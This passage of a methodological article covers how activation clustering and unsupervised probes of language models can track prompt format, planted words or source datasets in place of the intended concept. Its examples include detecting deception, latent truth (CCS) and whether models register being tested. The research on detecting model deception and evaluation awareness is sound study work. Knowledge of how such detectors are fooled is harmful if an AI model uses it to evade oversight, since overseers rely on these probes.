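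None of the 12 pipelines removed the effects of head motion or the slow blood-flow changes on switching. Global signal regression removed most of the blood-flow effect from whole-scan connectivity, but the effect on switching stayed above chance. The most successful pipelines regressed out 50 or 200 components taken from white matter. After this cleaning, connectivity varied much less from window to window, and some of the lost variation had no clear link to any of the four processes. Xifra-Porxas and colleagues suggest that it may have come from something they hadn't studied, such as blood pressure, or may have been real brain activity, but they can't tell which from their data.

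The study may overstate the role of blood flow. The researchers estimated the slow changes by fitting their model of each scan to its global signal, which may partly reflect alertness. Some of what they counted as nuisance could therefore be brain activity. They also compared windows with one another rather than clustering them, so their results don't show what share of published states nuisance explains.

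The study tested whether nuisance could explain why states follow the person. Connectivity in the artificial scans identified the right person out of 392 up to 40% of the time, compared with about 0.3% for guessing, so people evidently have characteristic ways of moving and breathing. But the real scans identified people 52% to 99% of the time, and the pipelines that removed the most nuisance did best. Motion and breathing therefore probably don't account for most of what distinguishes one person's connectivity from another's.

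### Scoring a match

An analyst could give a language model 400 prompts, half of which lead it to deceive someone and half to answer honestly. The analyst could then sort the model's activations into two clusters and compare the clusters with the "deceptive" and "honest" labels.

| | Cluster 1 | Cluster 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 160 | 40 |
| Honest | 40 | 160 |

If the analyst names cluster 1 "deception", the name is right for 320 of the 400 prompts, an agreement of 80%.

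Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. If a label takes each of its values with probability p, its entropy is

H = −Σ p log₂ p.

Half the prompts are deceptive, so the entropy of the label is 1 bit before the cluster is known. In cluster 1, 80% of prompts are deceptive, and the entropy is −0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 = 0.722 bits. Cluster 2 has the same entropy. Mutual information is the reduction in entropy from knowing the cluster, here 1 − 0.722 = 0.278 bits.

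Random clusters also agree with labels to some extent, so analysts often use a score that corrects for chance. The Rand index is the share of all pairs of prompts that the clusters and the labels treat alike, by putting the two prompts either together in both or apart in both. For these clusters it is 0.679, and for random clusters of the same sizes it averages 0.5. *The Impact of Random Models on Clustering Similarity* (2017) gives the adjusted Rand index as

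(Rand index − expected Rand index) / (1 − expected Rand index),

which is 0.358 here. A score of 1 means that the clusters and labels are identical, 0 is what random clusters would get on average, and a negative score means less agreement than chance, as *Element-centric clustering comparison unifies overlaps and hierarchy* (2017) explains. The expected value depends on what counts as a random clustering. The usual version keeps the number and sizes of the clusters fixed.

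Mutual information needs a similar correction, because it tends to rise with the number of clusters. If you sorted the 400 prompts at random into 200 clusters of two, about half the clusters would contain two prompts of the same kind. These meaningless clusters would have about 0.5 bits of mutual information with deception, more than the 0.278 bits from the two real clusters.

Adjusted mutual information corrects for this in the same way as the adjusted Rand index. But according to *FastAMI* (2023), it still favours larger numbers of clusters when an analyst compares several clusterings with one fixed set of labels, so it isn't a safe way to choose k. When Romano, Nguyen and colleagues reviewed the matter in *Adjusting for Chance Clustering Comparison Measures* (2015), there was little guidance on which of the two adjusted scores to use, and many people reported both.

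The clusters match deception on all of these scores because they separate the prompts by format, which is correlated with deception. Of the deceptive prompts, 80% are in format A, say a role-play script, and 80% of the honest prompts are in format B, a plain question. Cluster 1 contains every prompt in format A and no others. A correction for chance can't reveal this, because the match with deception isn't due to chance.

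### Comparing prompts in the same format

To separate deception from format, the analyst can look at one format at a time. All 200 prompts in format A are in cluster 1, and 160 of them are deceptive. Within this format, knowing a prompt's cluster doesn't help predict whether it is deceptive, so the mutual information between cluster and deception is zero. It is also zero within format B.

Conditional mutual information is the average of these values, weighted by the number of prompts in each format. The clusters therefore have 0 bits of information about deception given format. To calculate their information about format given deception, we look at the deceptive and honest prompts separately. The deceptive prompts are 80% format A and 20% format B, which is an entropy of 0.722 bits. Knowing the cluster reduces this entropy to 0. The reduction is also 0.722 bits for the honest prompts, so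 the clusters have 0.722 bits of information about format given deception.

All of this evidence comes from the 80 prompts that break the usual pattern (the 40 deceptive ones in format B and the 40 honest ones in format A). If the clusters had followed deception, these prompts would have been in the opposite clusters, and the two figures would have been swapped.

Collecting more prompts with the unusual combinations of format and honesty from the start is better. With 100 prompts in each combination, clusters that follow format would match the deception labels on exactly 50% of prompts and have zero mutual information with them, so there would be no reason to name the clusters after deception.

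### Shuffling labels within a format

Conditional mutual information is rarely exactly zero in real data, even when the clusters are unrelated to the concept, because small groups of prompts produce chance matches. An analyst can estimate how large a value to expect from chance by repeatedly shuffling the labels and recalculating the score.

Ordinary shuffling mixes the deception labels across all 400 prompts. Agreement then averages 50%, with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points, so the observed 80% is 12 standard deviations above the average. This is overwhelming evidence that the clusters are related to deception, but they are related through format. *The conditional permutation test for independence while controlling for confounders* explains that ordinary shuffling can't test for a relationship that remains after allowing for a third variable. Here, shuffling breaks the link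 between deception and format as well as the link between deception and the clusters.

The remedy is to shuffle only among prompts in the same format, which statisticians call permuting within strata. *Analysis of Conditional Randomisation and Permutation schemes with application to conditional independence* (2022) describes the procedure and uses it to test conditional mutual information.

1. Group the prompts by format.
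2. Shuffle the deception labels within each group, independently of the other groups.
3. Calculate the score for the shuffled labels.
4. Repeat many times, and count how often the shuffled score is at least as high as the real one.

Format A still has 160 deceptive labels after each shuffle, and all its prompts are still in cluster 1. Agreement is therefore always 80%, as in the real data, so the p-value is 1. Shuffling within each group works because the labels in a group are interchangeable if they are unrelated to the clusters within that group, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains.

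The analyst can test format in the same way, by shuffling the format labels separately among the deceptive and the honest prompts. The clusters agree with the shuffled formats on about 68% of prompts, compared with 100% for the real formats. So the clusters follow format, and their agreement with it isn't a side effect of deception.

Some nuisance variables, such as prompt length, take too many values to group by. *The conditional permutation test for independence while controlling for confounders* (2018) describes dividing them into bins as the usual solution. Deceptive prompts may still be longer than honest ones within a wide bin, while a narrow bin may contain too few prompts to shuffle. Grouping by several variables at once can also leave too few prompts in each group. For example, two formats, ten topics, five sources and four length bins make 400 combinations, so 400 prompts would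 average only one per group.

A comparison can also control for too much. If deceptive answers are longer because deceiving someone takes more explanation, comparing only answers of the same length will hide part of the effect of deception.

### Shuffling whole documents and scans

So far each prompt has provided one activation. Many analyses instead use every sentence in a document or every time point in a scan, and neighbouring samples resemble each other. Treating them as independent can make a coincidence look like strong evidence.

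Suppose there are eight documents of 100 sentences each, four deceptive and four honest, and two clusters that group sentences only by document, with four whole documents in each. The clusters will match the deceptive and honest labels on at least 75% of the sentences about half the time by chance (34 of the 70 ways of choosing four documents out of eight). But if an analyst shuffled the labels of all 800 sentences individually, 75% agreement would be 14 standard deviations above the shuffled average.

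The analyst should instead shuffle the labels of whole documents, so that all 100 sentences in a document still share one label. *Permutation inference for the general linear model* calls this whole-block exchangeability, and uses "within-block" for shuffling inside a block, as in the format test. To allow for both format and document, the analyst can shuffle whole documents among those in the same format. *Multi-level block permutation* (Winkler, Webster and colleagues, 2015) extended the method to such nested blocks, for brain studies with repeated measurements or members of the same family.

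Shuffling labels between whole documents often shows how little data there is. Eight documents, half deceptive and half honest, allow 70 arrangements of the labels. Swapping "deceptive" and "honest" throughout leaves mutual information unchanged, so even perfect clusters tie with one other arrangement, and the lowest possible p-value is 2/70, about 0.03. With six documents, split the same way, it is 2/20, or 0.1, however long the documents are. Restricting the shuffles can also make real effects harder to detect, as Winkler and colleagues acknowledge. Adding documents helps with this, but adding sentences to the same documents doesn't.

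Xifra-Porxas and colleagues used the same idea to test which nuisance effects were larger than chance. They paired each person's brain scan with someone else's pulse, breathing or motion record, and repeated this 1,000 times. The swapped records were as smooth as the real ones and had similar rhythms, but could match the scan only by chance.

When the label changes within a document or scan, as the tasks did for Gonzalez-Castillo and colleagues, the analyst can shuffle the points in blocks of neighbours. *Increasing the reliability of data analysis of functional magnetic resonance imaging* applies this method to brain scans. The method requires the blocks to be approximately interchangeable if there is no real effect, which may not hold for a language model's reasoning because the opening of a solution usually differs from its ending. An analyst could allow for this by swapping labels only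 between passages at similar positions in different solutions.

### When format and concept coincide

If every deceptive prompt is in format A and every honest prompt is in format B, two clusters that perfectly match one label also perfectly match the other. The table compares this design with the earlier ones for clusters that match the formats exactly.

| Prompts | Agreement with deception | Bits about deception | Bits about deception, given format | Bits about format, given deception |
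|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% overlap | 80% | 0.278 | 0 | 0.722 |
| 100 in each combination | 50% | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Complete overlap | 100% | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The zero for deception given format means something different in the last row, because every prompt in format A is deceptive and there are no honest prompts in the same format to compare with them. The clusters would have produced the same data if they had followed deception instead of format, so a more sophisticated statistic wouldn't help and the analyst needs new prompts.

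To avoid mistaking this for a negative result, an analyst can report conditional mutual information alongside its maximum, the entropy of the concept within each format. The result for deception is informative with 80% overlap, where it is 0 out of a possible 0.722 bits, but not with complete overlap, where the maximum is also 0.

### When nobody recorded the confound

All these methods require the analyst to know about the nuisance variable. If nobody had recorded the format of the 400 prompts, the analyst would see only 80% agreement, 0.278 bits and a tiny p-value, and could not detect a problem from those numbers.

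An inaccurate record of the formats can also mislead the analyst. If a script labels the formats automatically and gets one prompt in ten wrong, at random, the clusters still equal the true formats, but their information about deception given the recorded format rises from 0 to about 0.10 bits. With 400 prompts, this increase is easily significant, so the analyst would wrongly conclude that the clusters contain something about deception beyond format. The nuisance regression described earlier failed for a similar reason.

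An analyst who still has the prompts can measure their length, punctuation or vocabulary at any time. The origin of a prompt is harder to recover from the text, so it is worth recording the source dataset and the person or model that wrote the prompt when collecting it.

An analyst can look for unrecorded confounds by reading the prompts that ended up in the wrong cluster. In the example, all 40 deceptive prompts in the "honest" cluster are plain questions, and all 40 honest prompts in the "deception" cluster are role-play scripts. Someone who read even ten of each would probably notice the difference in format.

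## Repeating the clustering on prompts that separate concept from wording

The problem that Nielsen and colleagues found in fMRI also occurs in language models. When prompts differ more in wording, or in an opinion they mention, than in the intended concept, the clusters often reflect that difference instead. Researchers have shown this most clearly by deliberately adding a distraction to the prompts and repeating the analysis. The best-studied case began as an attempt to find truth in a model's activations.

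### Looking for truth without labels

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS) to find out what a language model has learned about a question even when its output is wrong. CCS, which Cluster-Norm later tried to improve, uses contrast pairs such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", exactly one of which is true.

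The two activations in a pair differ because only one text is true and because one ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". The difference in endings is more obvious, so k-means would probably put all the "Yes" texts in one cluster. Burns and colleagues therefore subtracted the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and did the same for "No". Centring groups separately can erase a concept, but it is safe here because they balanced the questions so that each answer was right half the time.

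CCS then trains a probe that turns each activation into a probability that the text is true. If the probe gives p⁺ to the "Yes" version and p⁻ to the "No" version, its loss (the quantity that training tries to reduce) is

(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The formula uses no labels. Its first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, and its second term stops the probe from answering 0.5 to everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

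Burns and colleagues tested CCS on ten datasets and six models. Across five of the models (the sixth had trained on most of the datasets), CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. They also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions. This cut the accuracy of one model's own answers, UnifiedQA's, from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's accuracy on that model went from 82.1% to 83.8%.

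CCS sorts the answers into two groups but doesn't determine which group is true. Burns and colleagues called the groups "true" and "false" in whichever order gave the higher accuracy, so labels played a small part in the evaluation. Their larger claim was that few features of a language model other than truth would satisfy both terms of the loss.

### Why any two-way split satisfies the loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved this claim wrong in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. Any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it mentions an animal, can be written as a value h, which is 1 if the question has the property and 0 if it doesn't. A probe can then assign h to the "Yes" version of the question and 1 − h to the "No" version.

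The first term of the loss is (h + 1 − h − 1)², which is zero. The second is also zero, because either h or 1 − h is zero. A sum of squares can't be negative, so this probe minimises the CCS loss. It answers "Yes" to "Are cats birds?" and to every other question about animals, yet its loss is the same as that of a probe that gets every question right.

The theorem proves that such a probe exists, but not that training will find it or that a linear probe can represent it. In practice, requiring the probe to be linear often restricts it little, because a linear probe can fit almost any labelling of the training texts, even a random one, if each activation contains many more numbers than there are texts. The split the probe learns then depends on what is most prominent in the activations, as it does for k-means.

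### Planting a distraction

To find out what is most prominent in a model's activations, Farquhar and colleagues compared ordinary prompts with prompts that contained a distraction. They tested Chinchilla-70B, T5-11B, and T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of T5-11B further trained to follow instructions. They ran every method with 50 random seeds.

Besides CCS, they tried k-means and principal component analysis on the difference between the two activations in each pair. If a model represents truth along some direction, subtracting the "No" activation from the "Yes" activation gives a vector that points one way when "Yes" is right and the opposite way when "No" is right. K-means with two clusters should then divide the questions by their answers.

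The task in the first experiment was to judge the sentiment of film reviews, as in the Cluster-Norm tests. Farquhar and colleagues added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. All three methods identified the sentiment well on Chinchilla without these words, but accuracy fell to about 50%, the level expected from guessing, when the words were added. K-means and principal components separated "Banana" from "Shed" with high accuracy instead. CCS gave different results for different seeds, and it separated the two words perfectly on a substantial number of them.

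This shows that the failure can happen, but "Banana" is an extreme distraction, especially at the end of the prompt, where the researchers recorded the activation. In a more realistic second experiment, each prompt said that an expert called Alice thought the review was positive or negative, with her opinion chosen at random. All three methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately but failed to predict the review's sentiment.

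The methods may not have detected Alice's opinion either. If Alice thinks the review is positive and the prompt ends with "positive", the same word appears twice. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the methods could have detected whether the two words match, which requires no representation of anyone's beliefs.

The third experiment did not state Alice's opinion directly. The task was to choose the topic of a text, and the prompt began with examples of Alice's answers. In the modified version, Alice disliked capitalism and gave the wrong answer whenever the topic was a company. On Chinchilla, almost half the CCS probes predicted Alice's wrong answer for texts about companies but stayed accurate on other topics. K-means and principal components mostly still found the right answer, so the subtler distraction had less effect.

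Another exception was the topic task on Chinchilla, where k-means and principal components still did well after the researchers added "Banana" and "Shed", because the answer was more prominent than the added word. These words also had less effect on T5-FLAN-XXL than on the other models, and with that model Alice had to give an opinion several times before the methods clearly followed it (the main test used five mentions). T5-FLAN-XXL is a version of T5-11B retrained on instructions, so that training is the most likely reason for the difference.

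On T5-11B, no unsupervised method did better than guessing at the topic task, even with ordinary prompts, but a probe trained with labels solved it. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that the information was present but not prominent enough for the unsupervised methods to find. That is plausible, but they report the labelled probe's accuracy on its training data, where a probe with thousands of inputs can do well by memorising.

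Ordinary changes of wording also affected the results. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, accuracy on Chinchilla improved when the prompt began with an instruction to interpret each question literally, although the instruction did not change which answers were true. The effect was less consistent on the two T5 models.

### Tests on newer models

More recent studies have found the same weakness, along with many cases where the method works. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) used Llama 3.1 8B to test how well CCS, principal components and several other methods recognise correct solutions to school maths problems. They added one of three distractions unrelated to correctness.

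| Distraction | Change in accuracy for most methods |
|---|---|
| A character agrees with one of the solutions | Fell by more than 10 percentage points |
| Extra punctuation in one of the solutions | Within 5 points |
| One of the solutions is in a different tense | Within 2 points |

Most natural differences in wording are probably closer to punctuation and tense than to "Banana". But Canavan and colleagues also found a serious failure without adding anything. They used political statements with two unrelated labels, one for factual correctness and one for political leaning. When the prompt asked about correctness, the predictions of nearly all the methods matched political leaning better. The exceptions combined many principal components. (A model of this size may not know whether many of the statements are correct, which would make political leaning easier to find.)

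The researchers also tested what happens when the two answers aren't equally common. If every solution in the training set is correct, "Yes" is always the true ending, so centring the two endings separately should remove the information about truth. CCS and principal components did perform significantly worse in this case. But when every solution was incorrect, they performed at least as well as with a balanced set, which surprised the researchers. The effect of separate centring is less predictable in a real model than in the arithmetic.

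The intended concept is sometimes easy to recover. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) ran CCS on Llama-2-7B with 30 seeds and nine datasets. Average accuracy was at least 99% on simple facts, such as which country a city is in, and 87% on film reviews. But it was only 59% on COPA, a dataset of questions about causes and effects, and 54% on another reasoning dataset.

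They found that the second term of the CCS loss, which was meant to prevent answers of 0.5, also makes the probe favour the directions in which activations vary most. This often helps, because the two texts in a pair are nearly identical and truth may well be the largest remaining difference. But it does harm when something else varies more than truth.

Moving the recording position by one token can change which component tracks truth. For the statements about cities, the top principal component of the differences was 99% accurate when Schouten and Bloem recorded activations at the answer. At the full stop that followed, it was 51% accurate, and the second component was 97% accurate. The model still represented truth clearly there, but an analyst who looked only at the top component would have missed it.

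Schouten and Bloem's own method looks for directions in which the two texts of a pair take opposite values, and gives each direction an eigenvalue that measures how strongly they do so. If the pairs differ in only one important way, the first eigenvalue should be much larger than the rest. On COPA, the first two both stood out. The first direction followed sentiment, separating, for example, an ending where guests go hungry from one where guests are gracious. The second direction predicted the right answer 70% of the time, slightly better than the best CCS run.

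This check gives a useful warning without needing labels. But if the right answer had always been the pleasant one, truth and sentiment would have shared a single large eigenvalue, and there would have been no warning.

A result that holds on short prompts can also fail on longer ones. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) describes 100 runs of CCS on Gemma 3, of which 70 reached at least 90% accuracy on general factual questions. In longer conversations, these 70 probes often did worse than chance on the same kind of question. Guessing would score near chance, so the probes may have found something that agreed with truth in short prompts and disagreed with it in longer conversations.

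A distinction that matters to an analyst is sometimes not prominent in the model. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) tested a method that searches for labels a model can easily predict from one another, rather than clustering activations. When the researchers invented a preference for poems that mention the sun, the method did no better than guessing.

### Clusters of circuits

Some researchers trace a circuit for each prompt, meaning the components that produce the model's answer and the connections between them. They then cluster the prompts by their circuits instead of by a single activation.

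Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, did this for sentences that introduce two people, say Mary and John, and stop just before the name of the person John gives something to, so the next word should be "Mary". They used only prompts that the model answered correctly. They measured the difference between two circuits as the share of their combined connections that appeared in only one of them, then clustered the circuits.

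Every prompt posed the same task, but the circuits formed distinct clusters. GPT-2 Small had two, one for each order of the names. Pythia-160M, given an almost identical set of prompts, had more, and they followed the surface wording of the sentence.

These clusters seem to reflect real differences in computation. In GPT-2, when the right name came second, several components marked it with a signal automatically described as "second item in a parallel pair". When the right name came first, that signal was useless, and the circuit relied on more general cues. Franco and colleagues caution that such descriptions are only suggestive because another language model wrote them. But a cluster that follows a template can still be informative about how a model works, as long as researchers don't name it after the task.

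They also translated the sentences into Spanish, French and Portuguese and traced circuits in a multilingual model, mGPT. The circuits clustered first by template and then by language. This is much like the fMRI data in which scans grouped by person before task, except that here the largest clusters contained circuits from different languages.

In a study of mixed tasks, the clusters came closer to what the analysts intended. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, estimated how much each connection contributed to the answer on each prompt, reduced these scores to 20 components, and ran k-means. They tried three mixtures of two tasks each, and in all three, every cluster contained prompts from only one task. For GPT-2, the two tasks were the name-prediction task above and completing repeated sequences.

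They also built a circuit from each cluster and tested it on new prompts. Circuits from the sequence clusters reproduced the model's behaviour on sequences but almost never on names, and the reverse was true for the name clusters. Circuits from random groups of prompts worked on both. So the clusters reflect a real difference in how GPT-2 handles the two sets of prompts.

But a sentence about Mary and John looks nothing like a repeated sequence. Each task in this mixture has its own format, so the clusters could have followed either the task or the format. The method also selected seven clusters for two tasks, and some of the extra clusters matched variants of the name task, such as sentences with three people or with letters in place of names.

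Within a single task, Rai and colleagues found seven pairs of variants where each variant's circuit failed on the other. K-means separated these well, putting at least 87% of the prompts in clusters dominated by one variant, although the researchers gave it the number of variants. For pairs with subtler differences, its clusters were not consistently better than random groups.

### A supervised probe with format and purpose crossed

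The remaining evidence comes from supervised methods, which use labels. It can show how much a result depends on the prompts, but not what clustering would find. Devbunova's study of whether models register being tested used a 2×2 design that varied purpose and format, with test questions and user requests each written in a structured and a free-form version. These are the shares of prompts that each probe labelled as evaluation.

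| Prompts | Probe trained on the first and fourth rows | Probe trained on the first four rows |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Opening lines from a dialogue benchmark | 0% | 100% |
| User requests rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Ordinary user requests | 0% | 0% |
| Benchmarks of harmful requests | 0% | 0% |

The first probe followed format in every row, including the last, where the harmful requests are also free-form. Rewriting user requests in a formal, academic tone without changing their structure had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to the layout of benchmark questions rather than their formality. Length doesn't explain the result either, because Devbunova had matched the benchmark questions and user requests for length.

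The second probe looks much better, but two results in the table cast doubt on Devbunova's conclusion that it learned the underlying concept. The second row contains only the first line of each dialogue. These lines have no obvious sign of being a test, yet the probe labelled all of them as evaluation. It labelled none of the 920 prompts in the last row as evaluation, although researchers wrote them specifically to test models. Both results would make sense if the probe had learned to recognise the source datasets, which were still correlated with purpose in this design.

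The rewriting model also filled in answers in some of the prompts, which hid part of the format effect. Before Devbunova removed them, the first probe labelled only 55% to 70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as evaluation, compared with 94% to 95% afterwards.

### Why more prompts in the same wording don't help

The two formats in a 2×2 design are only a small sample of possible wordings. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Valentin Noël tests many more. Noël wrote six framings that present a text as a test and six that present it as ordinary use, and put the same task text inside each. Each of the 36 pairs of test and ordinary-use framings produced a direction (the difference between the two average activations), which Noël scored by how well it separated 400 other prompts.

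Researchers had used such scores to ask whether larger models are more aware of being tested. Across four Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, the correlation between score and model size was +0.94 with one combination of framings, −0.02 with another and −0.82 with a third. All three paired the same test framing with a different framing for ordinary use. Of the 36 combinations, 21 gave a positive correlation and 15 a negative one. Two published studies had reported opposite trends, and both results lie within the range of these correlations.

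The trends across the four models depended on the wording. A correlation across so few models could easily be noise, but the trends for each combination largely agreed when Noël scored the directions on separate halves of the 400 prompts (0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement). Four models are still too few to establish how any of the trends would continue.

Noël then divided the variance in the scores among its possible causes. An invented example with two models and two wordings shows how this works.

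| | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Model B | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

The models have the same average, and so do the wordings, so neither explains any of the variance on its own. All of the variance is interaction, meaning that the effect of the wording depends on the model. A researcher who used only wording 1 would find model A ahead by 0.20. A thousand more prompts in wording 1 would make the estimate of that lead more precise, but it would still be wrong to conclude that model A is better overall.

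In the real data, the model accounted for only 0.8% of the variance. A separate decomposition included 12 ways of carrying out the method, all consistent with published descriptions. They differed in, for example, which layers to include and which tokens to drop before averaging. These choices accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other component.

To work out what would make the comparison reliable, Noël used a formula from the theory of educational and psychological measurement:

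reliability = M / (M + W/k + I/n + E/(kn)).

M is the variance between models, W and I are the variances from models responding differently to different wordings and different test items, and E is the remaining variance. The researcher chooses the number of wordings, k, and the number of sets of items, n. Adding items shrinks the I and E terms but leaves W/k unchanged. With one wording and unlimited items, the reliability is M/(M + W), which Noël estimates at 0.021. This implies that W is about 47 times as large as M. With unlimited wordings and the original items, reliability would rise to 0.541.

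The reliability of a single wording ranged from 0.012 to 0.263 across the three model families Noël tested. A common target for reliability is 0.80. Noël estimates that reaching it would take about nine wordings if models differ as much as published scores suggest, and ten for the OLMo-2 model family. The measured differences between the four Qwen2.5 models are so small that no number of wordings would be enough with the original items. These estimates are rough because each depends on only a few models.

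The same reasoning applies to clusters if we replace the model with the concept. If the effect of truth on the activations changes with the wording, we can use 10,000 prompts from one template to measure the effect very precisely in that template, but we learn very little about the effect in other templates.

Noël also checked the 400 scoring prompts with a simple classifier that used only their words, not the model's activations. It ranked a test prompt above an ordinary one 99.3% of the time. Anyone planning to cluster activations can run this check first. If the words alone are enough to identify the concept, clusters that match it may reflect only vocabulary.

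### A crossed design for clustering

Suppose an analyst wants to know whether two clusters represent truth. They could write ten wordings, five in a multiple-choice format and five in a conversational one, and put 40 true and 40 false statements in each wording, for a total of 800 prompts. They would then add one of two irrelevant words, say "morning" or "evening", to each prompt as a distractor, so that each word appears in half the true and half the false prompts of every wording.

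Truth, format and the planted word are now unrelated, so clusters that follow one of them perfectly will match each of the other two on exactly 50% of the prompts, as in the balanced version of the 400-prompt example.

Each source dataset should also supply both true and false statements. If the true statements come from one dataset and the false ones from another, the design has the same weakness as Devbunova's. When a language model rewrites prompts into a new format, it should also rewrite the prompts already in that format, so that its style doesn't become another difference between the groups. The analyst should then check a sample of the rewrites for unintended changes, such as answers the model has filled in. If a text doesn't make sense in every format, it is better to leave it out of all of them than out of one.

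The planted word tests how easily the clusters change. The analyst can begin with a single irrelevant word and make the distraction stronger, as Farquhar and colleagues did by repeating Alice's opinion up to seven times. If one mention is enough to make the clusters follow the word instead of truth, a natural regularity of similar strength, which the analyst might have missed, could do the same. If the clusters still follow truth when the distraction is strong, it is much safer to name them after truth. If even a very strong distraction doesn't affect the clusters, the analyst should check that the recorded token comes after it.

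A model may still represent truth even if its activations cluster by format. Because half the prompts in each wording are true, the analyst can subtract each wording's average activation without removing the difference between true and false prompts, then cluster again. They can also examine principal components after the first, since the second was the useful one in Schouten and Bloem's city statements. Each extra attempt makes a chance match more likely, so the final test needs prompts that weren't used to make these choices.

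Those prompts should use new wordings. The analyst can find the clusters with eight of the wordings, name them, and fix the centres and names. They then centre the prompts from each of the other two wordings and assign each prompt to the nearest cluster centre. Guessing would now score 50%, because the analyst can no longer swap the names to improve the match. A score well below 50% would mean that the clusters carry over to the new wording but their names don't, as may have happened with Gemma 3 in long conversations.

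Repeating this with a different pair of wordings left out each time gives a score for each of the ten. The analyst should report every score, because an average of 75% could mean 75% on each wording, or 100% on five and 50% on the other five. In the second case, the clusters may represent truth in multiple-choice questions and something else in conversation.

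## A case checked: hidden states in chain-of-thought reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026) treated each written solution as a series of measurements that switches between a few hidden states, much as fMRI researchers treat a scan. They concluded that training a model to reason reorganises these states. They ran an unusually large number of controls, so the study is a good one to check step by step.

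### From sentences to states

1. Sample a solution from the model, split it into sentences at punctuation marks, and record the activation at the last token of each sentence.
2. Train an encoder, a small network that compresses each activation into a short vector. It learns to give neighbouring sentences similar vectors, and to give different vectors to sentences that are far apart in a solution or come from different problems. Researchers call this contrastive learning. The encoder follows CEBRA, a method that neuroscientists developed for brain recordings.
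3. Assume that each state has its own rule for getting from one sentence's vector to the next.
4. Fit the states and rules by expectation-maximisation. This alternates between estimating how likely each sentence is to belong to each state under the current rules, and refitting the rules using those estimates as weights.
5. Repeat this for several numbers of states and keep the number with the lowest BIC.

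If z is a sentence's vector and s is the current state, the rule is

next z = Aₛz + bₛ + noise,

where the matrix Aₛ and the offset bₛ belong to state s. Suppose the vectors are single numbers, one state halves the number, and the other adds 1. The sequence 4, 2, 1, 2, 3 then starts in the halving state and switches after the third sentence. The value 2 occurs in both states, so k-means could not have separated them. An ordinary hidden Markov model describes where the activations are in each state, whereas this one describes how they move.

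Harrasse and colleagues compared four base models with versions trained to reason. Three of the trained versions (of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Qwen2.5-14B) were trained on solutions generated by another model, DeepSeek-R1. The fourth pair was Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B. The problems came from GSM8K and SVAMP (school maths), MATH-500 (harder maths) and MMLU-Pro (many subjects).

### What changed with reasoning training

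The table shows averages over the four datasets, with the base model first in each cell. Persistence is how often a sentence has the same state as the one before it. The distance measures how far each state's transition probabilities, including the probability of staying in that state, are from being equal. The last column is calculated from the second and third.

| Model | Effective number of states | Persistence | Distance from equal chances | Persistence − 1/number of states |
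|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 4.60 → 4.65 | 0.70 → 0.82 | 0.48 → 0.60 | 0.48 → 0.60 |
| Qwen-1.5B | 2.60 → 5.30 | 0.78 → 0.79 | 0.39 → 0.61 | 0.40 → 0.60 |
| Qwen-14B | 3.00 → 5.80 | 0.78 → 0.77 | 0.43 → 0.58 | 0.45 → 0.60 |
| Qwen-32B/QwQ | 5.25 → 5.59 | 0.74 → 0.79 | 0.55 → 0.60 | 0.55 → 0.61 |

The distance rose clearly in all four pairs, and Harrasse and colleagues treat this as their most consistent evidence that reasoning training gives transitions more structure. But if a model with K states stays in its current state with probability p, and otherwise moves to each of the others with equal probability, its distance is exactly p − 1/K. The last two columns agree to within 0.02, so persistence and the number of states account for almost all of the distance. The rise doesn't show that particular states tend to follow one another.

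Persistence hardly changed in two of the pairs, despite the paper's title, perhaps partly because the reasoning versions had more states. Harrasse and colleagues prove that splitting one state into identical copies can lower a model's persistence without changing its predictions, because moves between the copies count as switches. Comparing models with the same number of states is therefore fairer. When the researchers fixed the number at five, persistence was higher in the reasoning version for all 12 combinations of the three smaller pairs and four datasets.

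That result is consistent, but the length of the solutions could explain it. A solution that goes through five stages once each switches stage four times. If it has 10 sentences, there are nine steps between sentences, so persistence is 56%. If it has 50 sentences, there are 49 steps, and persistence is 92%. Models trained to reason usually write longer solutions, so they could look more persistent even if they went through the same stages. More sentences can also make BIC choose more states, as explained earlier. None of the controls matches the two models' solutions for length.

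In a more direct test, the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on 100,000 DeepSeek-R1 solutions and fitted the states at several points during the run. In the first quarter of training, the effective number of states rose from 5 to 6 on GSM8K and from 2 to 9 on MATH-500. But persistence fell over the run, which the researchers suggest may be because full recovery needs longer or more extensive training. The decline fits poorly with the claim that this kind of training induces persistent states.

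The benefit of having several states was also modest. On GSM8K and MATH-500, switching between states raised R², the share of the variation in the next vector that a model predicts, by 0.04 to 0.12 over a single linear rule. In all six comparisons, the gain was larger for the base model than for the reasoning version. By this measure, reasoning training doesn't make switching more useful for describing a solution, though it may change how the states behave.

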